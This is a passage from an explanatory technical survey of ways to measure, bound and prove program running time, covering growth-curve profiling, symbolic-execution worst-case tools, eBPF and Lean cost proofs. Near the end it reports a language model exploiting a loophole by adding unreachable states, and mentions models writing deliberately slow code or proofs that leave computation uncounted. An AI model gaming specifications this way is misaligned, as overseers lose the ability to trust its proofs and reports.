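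Goldsmith and colleagues found a block like this in banshee, a program that analyses C code. One function walked through a whole list each time it needed the last item. For an input of size n, the lists grew roughly with the square root of n, and the walking step ran about n^1.71 times. The largest input had 2.1 million elements of parsed code. According to the fitted curves, at ten million elements this step would run more often than any other line in the program. Storing a pointer to the last item would remove the loop.

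Trend-prof found that elsa, a C++ parser, scanned all the members of a set whenever it added one. The developer replied that the sets were small, which was true for the input sizes measured. But trend-prof's model predicted more than a billion scanning steps for an input of 100 million bytes, and the developer agreed that this was a performance bug, though a low-priority one.

The curves describe only the inputs that someone chose to run. The analysis in banshee takes cubic time in the worst case, yet on real C programs all of its top-ranked blocks grew more slowly than n². That would reassure a developer planning for ordinary use, but it can't be used to predict the running time on an input chosen by an attacker.

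### Choosing what to call the size

trend-prof relies on the user for a sensible measure of size, and a poor one changes the exponent. In one of their own tests, Goldsmith and colleagues sorted n random numbers between 1 and n with a quadratic method, but recorded the length of the text file as the size. Larger numbers have more digits, so the files grew faster than the lists did, and the fitted exponent was 1.78 instead of 2.

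*Input-sensitive profiling* (Coppa, Demetrescu and Finocchi, 2012) describes aprof, a tool that works out input size automatically. For each call of a routine, aprof counts the distinct memory cells the call reads before writing to them. A routine that adds up 500 numbers reads about 500 such cells, wherever the numbers came from. Programs tend to call the same routine many times on data of different sizes, so a single ordinary run can produce a curve of cost against input size. Coppa and colleagues found that single runs gave informative plots for most of the routines that matter for growth. A verifier could therefore use this method to spot a slow helper routine during a test that the program passes easily. *Algorithmic Profiling* (Zaparanuks and Hauswirth, 2012) describes another profiler that identifies a program's inputs automatically and infers a cost function from them.

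Coppa, Demetrescu and colleagues (2014) note in *Input-Sensitive Profiling with Dynamic Workloads* that neither of these tools accounted for data that arrives while a routine is running. If a routine reads a long file piece by piece into the same small area of memory, the tool records a small input however long the file is. The routine then seems to do more work on inputs of the same size.

### Runs that are too small

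Small runs can give a clean straight line with the wrong slope. Take a program that costs 1000n + n² steps, perhaps because it does some expensive preparation for each item and a cheap comparison for each pair. Its local slope, meaning the slope of the curve at one particular size, is

1 + n/(1000 + n).

| n | Cost of 1000n + n² | Local slope | Local slope of n log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,100 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
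| 100 | 110,000 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 110 million | 1.91 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 10.1 billion | 1.99 | 1.09 |

Between n = 10 and n = 1,000, the overall slope of this quadratic program is 1.15, while that of an n log n program is 1.24. A checker that tested only this range would rate the quadratic program as better. The change in slope is more informative here than its value. The slope of n log n falls as the input grows, while a rising slope means that a faster-growing term does not yet dominate. A checker can test for a rising slope by comparing the slope over its smaller sizes with the slope over its larger ones.

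Start-up time has a similar effect. *SwiftSolve* (Singh, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models plan, write and repair contest programs. The system runs each program at sizes 0, 1, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000, with a limit of two seconds per run, and fits a line to the runs that finish. A slope from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as linear growth and one from 1.5 to 2.5 as quadratic. If the slope is close to a boundary or the points are too scattered, a language model classifies the growth instead.

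Suppose this system tests a quadratic program that takes a millisecond to start and then performs 100 million steps a second. The runs at 50,000 and 100,000 items time out. The fitted slope for 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 items is 1.96, which is clearly quadratic. Including the run at n = 1, which measures almost nothing except start-up time, lowers the slope to 0.67, and the program counts as linear.

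### Curves depend on input shape

Varying the input size doesn't reveal worst-case growth if none of the inputs trigger it. SwiftSolve's standard generator writes only the number n, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this misses worst cases that depend on the input values, such as bad pivots in quicksort.

The choice of inputs can hide a difference in growth. Prim's algorithm, which connects all the nodes of a network using edges with the smallest total weight, is an example. A simple version takes about V² steps for V nodes. Another version keeps the candidate edges in a priority queue and takes about E log V steps for E edges. In a network of 1,000 nodes where every pair has an edge, E is about 500,000, so the simple version takes about a million steps and the priority-queue version takes about five million. If each node has only a few edges, for a total of 3,000, the simple version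 still takes about a million steps, but the priority-queue version takes about 30,000. On dense networks both versions have a slope of about 2, so a checker that used only dense networks could not distinguish them by slope.

In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) timed implementations of Prim's algorithm by ten language models. Run times grew more slowly with input size for four of the models than for the other six. Both groups' programs resembled existing implementations, so the six slower models may have reproduced a slower version from their training data.

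### Breaks in the curve

Extrapolation assumes that running time follows the same curve at larger sizes, but several ordinary things can change the curve. One is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose a linear program looks up one eight-byte number per item, in random order, on a machine with a 32-megabyte cache, which holds about four million numbers. If a lookup takes 10 nanoseconds in the cache and 100 in main memory, four million items take 0.04 seconds. With 40 million items, nine lookups in ten go to main memory and the run takes about 3.6 seconds. The log-log slope between these two sizes is 1.96, so the program looks quadratic. From 40 million to 400 million items, the slope returns to about 1.04. Counting instructions instead of measuring time avoids this false alarm, but it also misses a slowdown that users would notice.

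Numbers can also grow too large for a computer's counters. CodeAhoy's *Analysis of Algorithms*, an online textbook, gives measurements for bubble sort, a quadratic sorting method, that fall from about 1.34 billion at 32,768 items to 1.07 billion at 65,536, although doubling the input should roughly quadruple the value. The textbook suggests numeric overflow as the cause. The figures fit this well, since a 32-bit counter resets to zero at 2³², or about 4.29 billion, and adding that back gives 5.36 billion, four times the previous value. The textbook recommends removing such a point before fitting a curve. But if the overflow is in the program being tested, it may be making a loop stop early and return a wrong answer, so a checker should verify the output at that size before discarding the point.

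Programs may also change their method at a certain size. Many sorting routines use a simple quadratic method for short lists and a faster one for long lists, so a test on short lists measures only the simple method. The opposite also happens, as trend-prof found in the compiler gcc. When gcc searches the ancestors of a class in a C++ program, it uses a fast method unless two of them inherit from the same class. Nearly all searches in small source files used the fast method, but the slower one became much more common as the files grew. The fitted curves predicted that the slower method would be used more often than the fast one at around ten million bytes, about twice the size of the largest file tested. The fit is noisy, but it shows how an optimisation that works well in every test can stop helping at somewhat larger sizes.

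The same code can have different growth rates in different implementations of a language. Python's standard implementation, CPython, can often append to a string in a loop without copying the whole string each time. Xie and colleagues point out that another implementation, PyPy, may copy it, which makes the same loop quadratic. A verifier therefore has to measure growth on the implementation that users will run. Even then, no number of runs can rule out a change in growth just beyond the largest size tested, and no general procedure can determine for every program, by analysing its code, whether such a change occurs.

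### How ShadowProbe finds and confirms slow functions

ShadowProbe, the tool by Xie and colleagues, scans source code for suspicious functions, then uses growth curves to check the ones it finds. It scans first because large projects have too many functions to measure. CPython has more than 15,000 and the Java development kit more than 178,000. The tool looks inside loops for library operations such as searching a list, splitting a string, matching a regular expression and parsing a document. Each looks like a single step in the code that calls it, but takes longer on larger data.

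A function in Python's own code editor shows how such calls add up. It removes "<" characters from the beginning of a name. A loop checks the first character and, if it is a "<", replaces the name with everything after that character. Python strings can't change once they exist, so every replacement copies the rest of the name. For a name made of n such characters, the number of characters copied is

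(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = n(n − 1)/2,

or about five billion for n = 100,000. There is only one loop, and the line inside it looks trivial.

Computers copy neighbouring characters so quickly that an ordinary time limit doesn't catch this flaw. If each pass through the loop takes 100 nanoseconds and the machine copies ten characters per nanosecond, the total is about 100n + n²/20 nanoseconds. At n = 100,000 that is roughly half a second, so the function would pass a test with a two-second limit. But the local slope at that size is 1.98, so a checker that measured growth would catch the flaw. At n = 100 the slope is only 1.05, and neither check would catch it.

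ShadowProbe gathers the definitions that a selected function depends on by following references from one definition to the next until nothing is missing or it reaches a preset limit. The result is a small program that can run without the rest of the project.

A language model then writes several generators, each based on a different idea of what would make the function slow. ShadowProbe checks that each input's size is proportional to the requested n, because an input that grew as n² would make a linear function look quadratic. It sends any errors back to the model for repair and keeps the generator that produces the steepest growth in a few trial runs.

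ShadowProbe finds a range of input sizes whose runs are long enough to time reliably but short enough to finish, then picks sizes evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. It starts with both ends of the range and adds the geometric mean of neighbouring sizes. Between 100 and 1,000,000, the first addition is √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000, followed by 1,000 and 100,000. Even spacing on a linear scale would give the fit a less balanced set of points. ShadowProbe times the function three times at each size and classifies its growth as low-order (at most n log n), polynomial, exponential or unknown. It reports functions in the polynomial and exponential classes as flaws.

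It discards runs that fail or time out. This keeps meaningless times out of the fit, but it could also remove the points that would show a function suddenly becoming slow above some input size.

### ShadowProbe's accuracy

Xie and colleagues measured accuracy on the email module of Python's standard library. The scan selected 281 of the module's 529 functions. The researchers inspected all 281 for flaws, and graduate students with more than three years of security experience independently reviewed the results. They settled disagreements by discussion and found 69 flawed functions. The table compares the full system with versions that lack one part or use another language model, and with HypoFuzz, a Python fuzzer that the researchers adapted to search for long run times. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

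| Method | Functions reported | Really flawed | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe | 76 | 49 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Without collecting the surrounding code | 66 | 36 | 52.2 | 54.5 |
| With one generator per function | 62 | 37 | 53.6 | 59.7 |
| Without running anything | 12 | 5 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| With GPT-4.1 as the language model | 88 | 51 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model | 80 | 45 | 65.2 | 56.2 |
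| HypoFuzz, adapted | 5 | 5 | 7.2 | 100 |

Measurement made by far the largest difference. ShadowProbe found only 5 of the 69 flaws when it had to classify the growth from the code and the generator without running them. The fuzzer, which measured run times but had no language model to suggest slow inputs, also found 5. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers say its results depend heavily on special input strategies that they had to write by hand.

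The reviewers' judgement is the reference for all these figures. Some of ShadowProbe's 27 false alarms could be real flaws that the reviewers missed, and both the reviewers and ShadowProbe may have missed others. The recall figure also excludes the 248 functions that the initial scan dropped, although Xie and colleagues found only two more sources of slowness among them.

ShadowProbe's precision would be much lower on code with fewer flaws. In the email module, about a quarter of the selected functions were flawed, and it wrongly reported 12.7% of the sound ones. If one function in twenty were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, about 23% of its reports would be correct. A developer can sort through such reports, but a code reward that penalized every reported program would penalize many sound ones.

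ShadowProbe is also slow for use in training, even though the language model costs only about $0.006 per function. It took an average of 379 seconds per program on ten textbook Java programs. Keeping up with Beam's rate of about 41 attempts a second would require about 15,500 analyses running at once, roughly a tenth of the number needed if each attempt were fuzzed for an hour.

ShadowProbe did classify all ten Java programs correctly. An earlier tool, SPF-WCA, got nine right but classified the travelling salesman problem as polynomial when it is exponential. This problem asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and SPF-WCA could analyse it only for up to seven of them. Exponential growth is easy to mistake for polynomial growth over such a small range, because 2ⁿ and n^2.14 both increase about 64-fold between n = 1 and n = 7. ShadowProbe ran the program on up to 22 cities, where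 these two formulas differ by a factor of more than 2,500.

### Flaws in mature software

The researchers sorted ShadowProbe's reports by hand to arrive at the 162 flaws in real projects, so the number doesn't show how many false alarms they discarded. Maintainers have confirmed 61 of the 112 flaws in CPython, 5 of the 28 in the Java development kit, and all 11 in the compiler for the language Zig. The total of 84 confirmed cases overstates the number of separate mistakes. In the email module, for example, several of the reported functions call the same quadratic parser, so one repair could fix them together.

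One confirmed flaw had been in Python since 2013, in a feature called singledispatch, which picks a version of a function according to the type of its argument. To do this, Python works out the order in which a type inherits from its ancestors, and the code repeated this work for each ancestor. If every type inherits from the previous two, the number of calls grows like the Fibonacci numbers, from a few hundred for a chain of ten types to about 50 billion for a chain of 50. Real programs rarely have type hierarchies like that, which is probably why nobody noticed for so long. Storing the intermediate results removes the exponential growth.

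### Extending worst cases from small inputs to large ones

The reliability of a growth curve depends on the inputs used to measure it, and ShadowProbe depends on a language model to suggest worst-case inputs. *XSTRESSOR* (Saumya, Koo and colleagues, 2019) instead derives them from the program itself using symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values and records the conditions those values must meet for the program to follow a given path. A solver can then look for actual values that meet all the conditions.

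The number of paths grows too quickly to explore them all on large inputs. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes in a network, Saumya and colleagues counted 4 paths with three nodes, 56 with four and 2,592 with five. XSTRESSOR therefore explores every path only at small sizes, picks the path that takes the most computation at each size, and looks for a pattern in those paths' conditions.

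Insertion sort, for example, takes each item in turn and moves it left past every larger item. In the worst case, every comparison finds a larger item on the left. With four items at positions 0 to 3, the position of the moving item is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 over the six comparisons, and the position of the item it is compared with is 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. XSTRESSOR splits such sequences into runs that stay constant and runs that rise or fall by a fixed amount, then fits polynomials to their starting points, end points and lengths. From these it infers that item i must be smaller than every item before it, for each i from 1 to n − 1. It can then write out all 124,750 conditions for a list of 500 items without analysing the program at that size. The solver then produces a list that meets them, sorted from largest to smallest.

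Saumya and colleagues compared XSTRESSOR with SPF-WCA and WISE, two earlier tools that also learn from small sizes but still have to step through the program at the large size. For insertion sort on 200 items, XSTRESSOR took 14 seconds and WISE almost three and a half hours, while SPF-WCA ran out of memory. But XSTRESSOR was slower than WISE for Dijkstra's algorithm with 500 nodes, taking about three and a half hours compared with 52 minutes. None of the three tools could handle the travelling salesman problem.

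An input with 500 items is still small for a verifier. Insertion sort makes about 125,000 comparisons on it, which take just over a millisecond at 100 million steps a second. Exceeding a two-second limit would take about 20,000 items and 200 million conditions. XSTRESSOR already took six hours to reach eight million conditions on another program. Inputs of about 500 items are therefore more useful as points on a growth curve than as stress tests.

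XSTRESSOR also works on a narrower range of programs than a fuzzer. It handles one loop or group of nested loops at a time, so it can't handle a program whose worst case depends on several separate loops. It also can't analyse recursion that has no equivalent loop, and the positions in the conditions have to follow its simple patterns. Within these limits it can derive inputs from the code alone, whereas Singularity needs building blocks suited to the input format.

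XSTRESSOR's most important assumption is that the program behaves on large inputs as it does on small ones. Saumya and colleagues accept a polynomial once adding one more input size leaves it unchanged, and in one case study they learned from array sizes 2 to 6. If a program switches to another method at 1,000 items, those runs would not reveal the switch, and XSTRESSOR would extend a pattern that no longer produces the worst case. Running the program on the generated input would show whether it does as much work as predicted, but if it doesn't, the true worst case would still be unknown.

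## Proving or enforcing a bound on cost

A cost bound is a formula B(n) that someone has proved to be at least as large as a program's cost on every input of size n. Fuzzing gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost W(n), whereas a cost bound limits it from above:

highest cost measured ≤ W(n) ≤ B(n).

A single proof also covers sizes far beyond the largest test, where a growth curve has to rely on extrapolation.

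### A bound for a nested loop

Take a program that looks for duplicates in a list of n items by comparing each item with all the items before it. Suppose that the outer loop spends 2 steps on each item and the inner loop spends 4 steps on each comparison. Item number i has i − 1 items before it, so there are at most 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the cost is at most

2n + 4 × n(n − 1)/2 = 2n².

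At 100 million steps a second, a two-second limit allows 200 million steps. The program therefore meets the limit on every list of up to 10,000 items. If it stops as soon as it finds a duplicate, it will take far fewer steps on many lists, but the bound still holds.

Automatic tools often use a cruder rule. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a method that bounds a loop's cost by multiplying its maximum number of passes by the highest cost of one pass. If a tool knows only that the inner loop makes at most n passes, this rule gives 2n + 4n², about twice the true worst case. A checker using that formula would accept the program only for lists of up to about 7,000 items.

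The tool also has to work out how many passes each loop can make. The usual method is to find a ranking function, a quantity that is at least 1 whenever the loop starts another pass and that falls by at least 1 each time. Its starting value is an upper bound on the number of passes. For a loop that counts i up from 0 to n, the quantity n − i works.

### Stored credit that pays for later steps

Multiplying an operation's worst-case time by the number of times it runs overstates the total when the operation is only occasionally slow. For example, a queue is often built from two stacks, which allow adding and removing items only at the top. New items go onto the first stack, and items leaving the queue come off the second. If the second stack is empty when an item has to leave, the program moves everything over from the first, one item at a time, which puts the oldest item on top.

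In a queue built from two stacks, count each addition to or removal from a stack as one step. After n items have joined the queue, the next departure can take 2n + 1 steps. Multiplying this by n departures gives 2n² + n, or about 20 billion steps for 100,000 items. But each item moves between the stacks only once. Amortised analysis uses this fact by assigning 3 credits to each arrival, with each credit covering one step. One credit covers adding the item to the first stack, and the other two are saved for its later move to the second. Each departure adds one more credit. So n arrivals and n departures take at most 4n steps, or 400,000 for 100,000 items.

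Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost showed in 2003 how a computer could find such credits automatically, in their case to bound memory use. The method treats the number of credits on each item as an unknown and derives inequalities from the program's code. For the queue, let a be the charge for an arrival and d the charge for a departure, and let each item hold p credits on the first stack and q on the second. Then

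a ≥ 1 + p, p ≥ 2 + q, d + q ≥ 1.

The first inequality requires an arrival to supply enough credits for one step and for the credits the item keeps. The second covers the move, and the third covers the final removal. Together they give a + d ≥ 4, and the values a = 3, p = 2, q = 0, d = 1 reach that minimum. Linear programming solvers find such values quickly, even for thousands of unknowns.

Credits must not multiply when a program copies data. If a program keeps an old version of the queue and repeatedly removes the first item from that version, it has to move all the items every time, but the items hold only enough credit to be moved once. Hofmann and Jost's rules therefore make copies share the original's credits.

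In 2012, Jan Hoffmann, Klaus Aehlig and Hofmann presented Resource Aware ML, a programming language whose automatic resource analyser uses this idea. The analyser can assign credits to every pair of items in a list as well as to every item. With one credit per pair, a list of n items holds n(n − 1)/2 credits, enough to cover all the comparisons in insertion sort. The inequalities stay linear because the only unknowns are the credits per item and per pair. Researchers are still extending the method to more kinds of bounds and programs, as in *Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (2020) and *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026).

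### Finding the costliest path on small inputs

XSTRESSOR uses symbolic execution to extend worst cases from small inputs to large ones, a technique that grew out of older work on performance testing. In *WISE*, Burnim, Juvekar and Sen (2009) wanted to check whether an implementation is as fast as its algorithm should be. Their example was Jar, Java's tool for packing files into archives. Its update method searched a list for every file, so it took quadratic instead of linear time, which wasted 75% of the time spent building one of Java's own archives.

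WISE first explores every path through the program on very small inputs. It then picks the paths with the most decisions and looks for a rule about which way those decisions go. On larger inputs it explores only the paths that follow the rule.

One of the test programs inserts numbers into a sorted list. It compares each new number with the item at the current position and moves to the next item as long as the new number is larger. Three numbers can arrive in six orders, each with its own path through the program, and on the longest path the new number is larger in every comparison where that is possible. WISE's rule is therefore to take the "larger" branch whenever possible. For four numbers, only one path follows this rule, and a solver turns that path's conditions into the input 1, 2, 3, 4. For 15 numbers, the rule reduces about 1.3 trillion paths to one.

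The table shows some of the results that Burnim and colleagues published. The last two columns count decisions.

| Program | Paths at size 4 | Paths at size 5 | Longest path found at size 30 | Average for random inputs at size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list, insertion | 24 | 120 | 31 | 16 |
| Plain binary tree, search | 75 | 541 | 88 | 19 |
| Red-black tree, search | 216 | 1,320 | 25 | 16 |
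| Quicksort | 24 | 120 | 974 | 448 |
| Bellman–Ford (shortest routes) | 184,875 | not finished | 109,983 | 109,983 |
| Travelling salesman | 297 | not finished | not reached | not reached |

Every decision that can go either way may double the number of paths, so the number usually grows at least exponentially with input size. WISE explored all the paths of the Bellman–Ford program within minutes at size 4, but had not finished after 24 hours at size 5. A good rule lets WISE avoid this growth at larger sizes, but WISE must first explore enough small cases to find the rule.

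Burnim and colleagues proved that for every program, exploring all inputs up to some size N yields a correct rule, but the proof doesn't establish how large N must be. They worked out N by hand for their test programs, and it was always below nine. But Java's quicksort chose its pivots differently above 40 items, and they removed this switch because WISE would have had to explore every path up to 40 items. If each order of the items has its own path, as in the table, 40 items alone have about 10⁴⁸ paths.

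WISE had a different problem with merge sort, whose worst case alternates between taking an item from one list and from the other. WISE's rules cover each decision separately, so they could only allow both branches, and 2.2 million paths remained at 15 items. SPF-WCA, a later tool for Java programs, lets its rules depend on earlier decisions, which should help with such alternating patterns.

Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to generalise the worst-case conditions that SPF-WCA finds. Given the conditions at several small sizes, the model writes the conditions for a larger size, up to 30. A solver checks whether they are logically equivalent to the correct ones, and the model gets the main part of its reward only if they are. This check requires the correct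 conditions, so it can't confirm an answer at sizes that SPF-WCA can't reach. Some of the tasks may also be easy. In the paper's example, the conditions are identical at sizes 7, 10, 12 and 13, so a model could probably answer for size 14 by copying them.

*Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) combines symbolic execution with fuzzing. A fuzzer tries inputs quickly but rarely satisfies a narrow condition, such as a field that must contain one particular number. Badger's symbolic part builds a tree of the branches the program took on the fuzzer's inputs, picks a promising branch that no input has taken, and solves for an input that reaches it. The two parts exchange any input that reaches new code or has a higher cost than every earlier input.

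Badger produced a four-pixel picture that took an image-processing program 40 times as much work to process as the starting picture. This was the theoretical worst case, in which every pixel makes a loop run as often as it can. For insertion sort on 64 numbers, Badger took 61 minutes to find an input that required as much work as one the fuzzer alone found in 219 minutes, although Badger used two processor cores and the fuzzer used one. Badger did worse than the fuzzer on a hash table, where its best run produced 31 collisions out of a possible 63, compared with 39 for the fuzzer's best run.

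### Why no checker can decide growth for every program

No tool can always determine a program's growth rate. The standard argument starts from the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops on x. Suppose there were a checker that decided for every program whether its cost grows no faster than n². Given any P and x, one could write a new program Q that does the following with a list of n items:

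1. Run P on x for at most n steps.
2. If P has stopped by then, waste n³ steps. Otherwise, finish immediately.

If P never stops on x, Q takes about n steps on every list of n items. If P stops after k steps, Q takes at least n³ steps whenever n is at least k. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on Q to decide whether P stops on x. No procedure can decide this for every P and x, so the checker can't exist.

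Q is also a worst case for growth curves. If P stops after a billion steps, every measurement on fewer than a billion items shows linear growth.

Q always finishes and never takes much more than n³ steps, so it doesn't help to consider only programs that are guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Sidles asked about this case in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, and the computer scientist Emanuele Viola proved it undecidable.

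One slow run is enough to refute a claim with explicit numbers, such as "at most 5n² steps on every input". The claim that a program runs in polynomial time is harder to refute, because it requires only that *some* polynomial bound the running time on *every* input, and however slow a run is, a larger polynomial will still fit. Hájek (1979), in *Arithmetical hierarchy and complexity of computation*, proved that deciding whether a program runs in polynomial time is as hard as any question of the form "is there a number for which every case passes a simple check?" Leivant (2011), in *complexity of P-timeness*, expects a variant of the proof to work for a fixed exponent too. A verifier should therefore require a bound with explicit constants, which a test can at least refute.

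### Checkers that accept only what they can bound

The impossibility proof applies to checkers that must correctly answer yes or no for every program. A useful checker can also answer "unknown". If "unknown" counts as a rejection, the checker never accepts a program that exceeds the bound, but it also rejects some that stay within it.

*CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) presents such a checker, built as an extension to Clang, a compiler for C and C++. It is meant for real-time code, such as motor control, that has to finish within a fixed time. The programmer marks a function as real-time, and the compiler rejects the function if, for instance, it requests memory while running or contains a loop or recursion that the tool can't bound. The tool bounded 142 of the 220 loops in 29 standard test programs without hints from the programmer. It also bounded 616 of the 786 functions in a signal-processing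 library, after Dall'Olio supplied assumed ranges for their inputs.

The checker did less well on programs from a competition for complexity analysers. It proved a bound that holds for all inputs for 147 of 553 programs, while two established analysers, KoAT2 and CoFloCo, found bounds for 288 and 264.

Some of its bounds are also very loose. For merge sort on 256 items, it correctly found that the program calls itself at most 511 times, but it assumed that each call merges all 256 items. That gives a total of about 131,000 items, whereas merge sort actually merges 256 items on each of 8 levels, or 2,048. A verifier that rejected programs based on this bound would reject merge sort, a standard fast sorting method.

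Narrower rules are easier to check automatically. JavaCard is a version of Java for smart cards, which have very little memory. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a formally verified checker that makes sure JavaCard programs never request memory inside a loop, so their memory use has a fixed limit. This rule also excludes many harmless programs.

Linux takes a similar approach with eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A kernel program that ran forever could freeze the machine. Before loading a program, the eBPF verifier follows the paths through it one instruction at a time and tracks the possible values of each variable. It rejects the program if the check hasn't finished after a million instructions. Just 20 if-else branches in a row create about a million paths, so the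 verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches a situation that an earlier check has covered.

Until 2019, the eBPF verifier rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every pass within its instruction limit. It rejects a loop of 100,000 passes with 20 instructions each, because that comes to two million instructions, even though the loop would finish in a fiftieth of a second at 100 million instructions a second. Linux later added a way to run loops of up to about 8.4 million passes without the verifier following each one. Nesting one such loop inside another allows about 70 trillion passes, which would take more than eight days at 100 million passes a second. A guarantee that a program will eventually finish can therefore be of little practical use.

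Some regular-expression engines achieve a much tighter bound by restricting the patterns they accept. Examples are Google's RE2, the engine in Go's standard library, and regex, a separate package maintained by Rust's developers. They use the approach Cloudflare turned to after its outage. The engine reads the text once, without backtracking, and keeps a set of all the pattern positions it could have reached so far. If the pattern has m positions and the text has n characters, a search takes at most about m × n steps.

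The problematic part of Cloudflare's pattern has about five positions, and a text with a thousand x's after the equals sign has 1,002 characters, so the search takes about 5,000 steps, compared with about a million for a backtracking engine. In exchange, users of non-backtracking engines give up features such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part exactly.

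Even with this guarantee, someone who controls the pattern can make matching slow, because a pattern with a thousand repetitions can have a thousand times as many positions. The guarantee also covers only a single search. Finding all the matches in a text can take quadratic time, because each new search may read most of the remaining text.

### Limits enforced while a program runs

An operating system can limit a program's use of resources without analysing the program, by stopping it after a fixed amount of processor time or refusing it more memory. These limits protect the machine's other users. In the *Ripple* project, AI agents wrote about 768,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics. *Ripple* (2026) reports that the agents ran their checks on a shared server with about 503 GB of memory and a quota of 256 GB per user. One user's runaway job could therefore take up only about half the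 memory, although two users' jobs together could still exhaust it.

Whether a program exceeds a time limit can depend on how busy the machine is. Instruction metering avoids this by counting instructions and stopping the program when it has used up its budget. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, assigns each instruction an amount of a unit called gas. Users set a gas limit in advance. If a contract runs out, Ethereum reverses the contract's changes, but the user still pays the fee. A limit in seconds would not work because the thousands of computers in the network have to reach the same result.

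A meter detects high resource use only when it happens. In one experiment, Noller and colleagues used Badger to search beforehand for inputs that cause it. They started with a contract that processes 50 items and an input that used 3 units of gas. Badger found inputs that used 16.2 million units on average, against 11.9 million for the fuzzer alone. A developer who knows about such inputs can change the contract before a user's transaction fails.

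Stopping a slow program leaves the user without an answer. A time limit on each request also doesn't limit the total load. On a server with ten processors and a two-second limit, five slow requests a second can keep every processor busy.

A developer who knows a bound on a program's running time can prevent slow runs by limiting the input size. The duplicate finder takes at most 2n² steps, so if a service rejects lists of more than 10,000 items, the finder will never run for more than two seconds. Apache's default limit of 100 fields made its quadratic method harmless in the same way.

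### Cost proofs written by language models

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking a finished one is routine. An unreliable language model can therefore write the proof, as long as the proof checker is sound and the theorem states the intended property.

Most work on verified code proves only that the answers are correct. In Henniger, Chong and Amin's *Djinnlang* (2026), a person writes a specification, and a language model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The specification must define exactly one correct output for each input, but the model can still choose a slow method. Henniger and colleagues point out that a model could even write code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs, and they leave a way of specifying complexity bounds to future work.

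A proof about cost needs a definition of what counts as a step. *CSLib* (2026), a computer science library for the proof language Lean, provides a counter that a program increases at chosen operations, such as comparisons. A proof can then show that the counter's final value does not exceed some bound. But if the program's author forgets to count a slow operation, the checker still accepts the proof even though the bound is too low.

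Dall'Olio instead has the compiler extension count operations automatically. For each function it can handle, the extension writes a certificate containing ranking functions and the facts needed to confirm them. A separate checker verifies the certificate using only integer arithmetic, and a Lean proof shows that any certificate it accepts gives a valid bound. In the 29 test programs, the checker accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 functions that had a bound. Anthropic's Claude wrote the compiler extension and much of the roughly 11,000 lines of Lean. The extension and an ordinary solver produce the certificates, so checking another function requires no language model.

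The Lean proof doesn't cover the translation from C into the certificate's simpler language. For 152 of the functions, Dall'Olio guarded against errors with a second, independent translation that the checker compared with the first. The checker handles conditionals, loops and calls to functions it has already checked, but not recursion. Its bounds count operations, and converting them into seconds would require knowing the worst-case duration of each operation on a particular processor.

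Language models have also written cost proofs for algorithms they designed. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, asked them for randomised methods of finding the best string of n bits using only a score for each string tried. The cost is the expected number of strings tried. The models worked in stages, proposing an algorithm, choosing a measure of its progress and then proving in Lean how fast it progresses. Of 15 runs with recent Claude models, 12 ended with a complete proof. The models contributed between about 1,100 and 2,900 lines of Lean to each proof.

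Lehre invented a problem for the study. Working in stages, a model designed an algorithm for it and proved that the algorithm needs on the order of n² tries. A standard evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps improvements, needs exponentially many. When Lehre asked for the algorithm and proof in a single step, the model submitted plain random search, which also needs exponentially many tries.

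Many of the proved bounds are loose. For one standard problem, the model's bound was 4(n + 1)(n + 2)² tries, although the algorithm takes about 0.68n². At n = 100, the bound is 4.2 million tries, while the actual number is about 6,800. After Lehre supplied one more inequality, the bound fell to about 112,000.

Two of the completed proofs correctly bound the number of tries an algorithm makes, but they put no limit on its computing time. Both concern a version of vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a network. No fast method is known for networks in general. The models' algorithms used a modest number of tries to discover the network's edges and then computed the best answer internally, a step the theorem doesn't count. A model also exploited a loophole in an early version of the system. One condition required the algorithm to differ from random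 search in at least one state, and the model satisfied it by adding states that the algorithm could never reach.

The models generated between 144,000 and 1.1 million tokens for each completed proof with a recorded count. Some of these counts are too low, because Lehre counted only the last round when a run had several. That many tokens may be practical for an important library function, but it is far too many for each of the millions of programs that a model writes during training.

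## Language models as judges of efficiency

A language model can also read a program and estimate its efficiency without running it or proving anything about it. This takes a single request, so a developer can use it on code that nobody would spend an hour fuzzing. The reliability of the estimate depends on what the model has to judge.

A judge may have to name a program's complexity class, such as O(n²), say which of two programs is faster, or point to code that will be too slow. A model that does one of these well may do another badly. Two linear programs belong to the same class even if one is 50 times slower, so classifying programs correctly doesn't establish which is faster, nor does ranking them by speed establish how their running times grow. To flag slow code usefully, a model also has to judge whether the input will ever be large enough for the slowness to matter. Apache's quadratic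 method, for example, never received input that large.

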